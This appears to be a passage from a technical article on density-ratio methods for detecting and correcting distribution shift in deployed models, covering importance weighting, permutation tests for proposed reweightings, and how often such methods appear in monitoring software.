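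The density ratio can be used to weight labelled reference data, unlike the witness function. Suppose again that the model is wrong when x is above 1. Its error rate is 15.9% on the reference data and 30.9% on the running example's new data. Weighting each labelled reference point by the ratio, exp(0.5x − 0.125), gives an average error of 30.9% without any new labels. With the true ratio, 1,000 reference labels give about as precise an estimate of the new error rate as 390 new labels would. This method assumes covariate shift, and without it the weighted estimate can be badly wrong.

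Estimated ratios can also fail without warning. Leong used logistic regression on embeddings to estimate weights, limited to values between 0.1 and 10. A method then used these weights to output a set of possible labels that should include the correct one 90% of the time. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so nearly every reference point got the same minimum weight, and equal weights don't correct for shift.

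Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before fitting restored useful weights. On jailbreak prompts, the share of sets containing the correct label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for Google's ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again. The gains are hard to interpret because the reference prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the shift was more than a covariate shift. RuLSIF's ceiling on large ratios would not obviously have helped, because the estimates were near zero at the reference points.

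### Testing a proposed reweighting

Bordino and Berrett (2025), in *Density Ratio Permutation Tests with connections to distributional shifts*, test whether a given set of weights accounts for the whole shift. Their null hypothesis is that the new density is proportional to the reference density multiplied by a chosen function r. If r is constant, this is the ordinary two-sample test. Otherwise, points with a high r are more likely to belong to the new sample under the null hypothesis, so the test draws each shuffle of the sample labels with probability proportional to the product of r over the points labeled "new".

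In the example with six brightness values, suppose the new sample is 3, 5 and 6 and the proposed density ratio is r(x) = x, so an image twice as bright has twice the ratio. The real split has weight 3 × 5 × 6 = 90, the split with 4, 5 and 6 as the new sample has weight 120, and the weights of all 20 splits add up to 735. The test statistic is the new average minus the reference average. Only these two splits have a statistic at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is (90 + 120)/735, or 0.29. With equal weights it would be 2/20, or 0.10, so the proposed reweighting makes the observed gap less surprising.

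With larger samples, a Markov chain draws the shuffles. If r is fixed in advance, the false positive guarantee is exact for any sample size and any statistic. Bordino and Berrett also adapt MMD to this null hypothesis and prove that the resulting test is minimax optimal for smooth differences. They chose not to resample the reference data according to r and run an ordinary test, because that usually leaves far fewer effective points and so less power.

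In monitoring, the most useful application is to check the assumption of covariate shift. Under covariate shift, the ratio of the joint densities of input and output depends only on the input. A developer can therefore fit r on the inputs, for example with uLSIF, and use labelled pairs to test whether r matches the ratio of the joint densities. A rejection suggests that the relation between input and output has changed as well, or that r is poorly fitted. When r is fitted on part of the data, as Bordino and Berrett do, the false positive rate can exceed its nominal level by an amount that depends on the error in r. The check also needs some labels for new data, although the weights are meant to avoid that need.

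### Density ratios in monitoring software

KLIEP, uLSIF and RuLSIF are largely missing from these monitors. Dolin and colleagues list 11 candidate tests for clinical monitoring, including MMD, KS and the Friedman–Rafsky test, but none is based on a density ratio. The five tests that Pullu and colleagues ran at Trendyol don't use one either, and the seven methods that Nguyen and colleagues compared with D3M don't include KLIEP, uLSIF or RuLSIF. According to Pullu and colleagues, most production monitoring tests single columns because such tests take little compute and are easy to report.

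Alibi Detect, an open-source monitoring library, includes a close relative of uLSIF alongside KS, MMD and classifier tests. This method uses least squares to estimate the density difference p − q instead of the ratio p/q. The difference stays small where both densities are small, so the method avoids the unbounded values that RuLSIF was designed to control, but it can't supply importance weights for reusing old labeled data.

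Monitoring systems that use a density ratio often get it from a classifier. *Failing Loudly* trained a classifier to tell new images from old ones, and suggested labelling the images the classifier most confidently classed as new to check whether the monitored model failed on them. Leong's weights came from logistic regression. KLIEP, uLSIF and RuLSIF are easier to find in estimation packages, such as densityratio and densratio for R, than in monitoring tools, so an operator who wants to monitor with them has to add a threshold, a test schedule and a way to handle dependent data.
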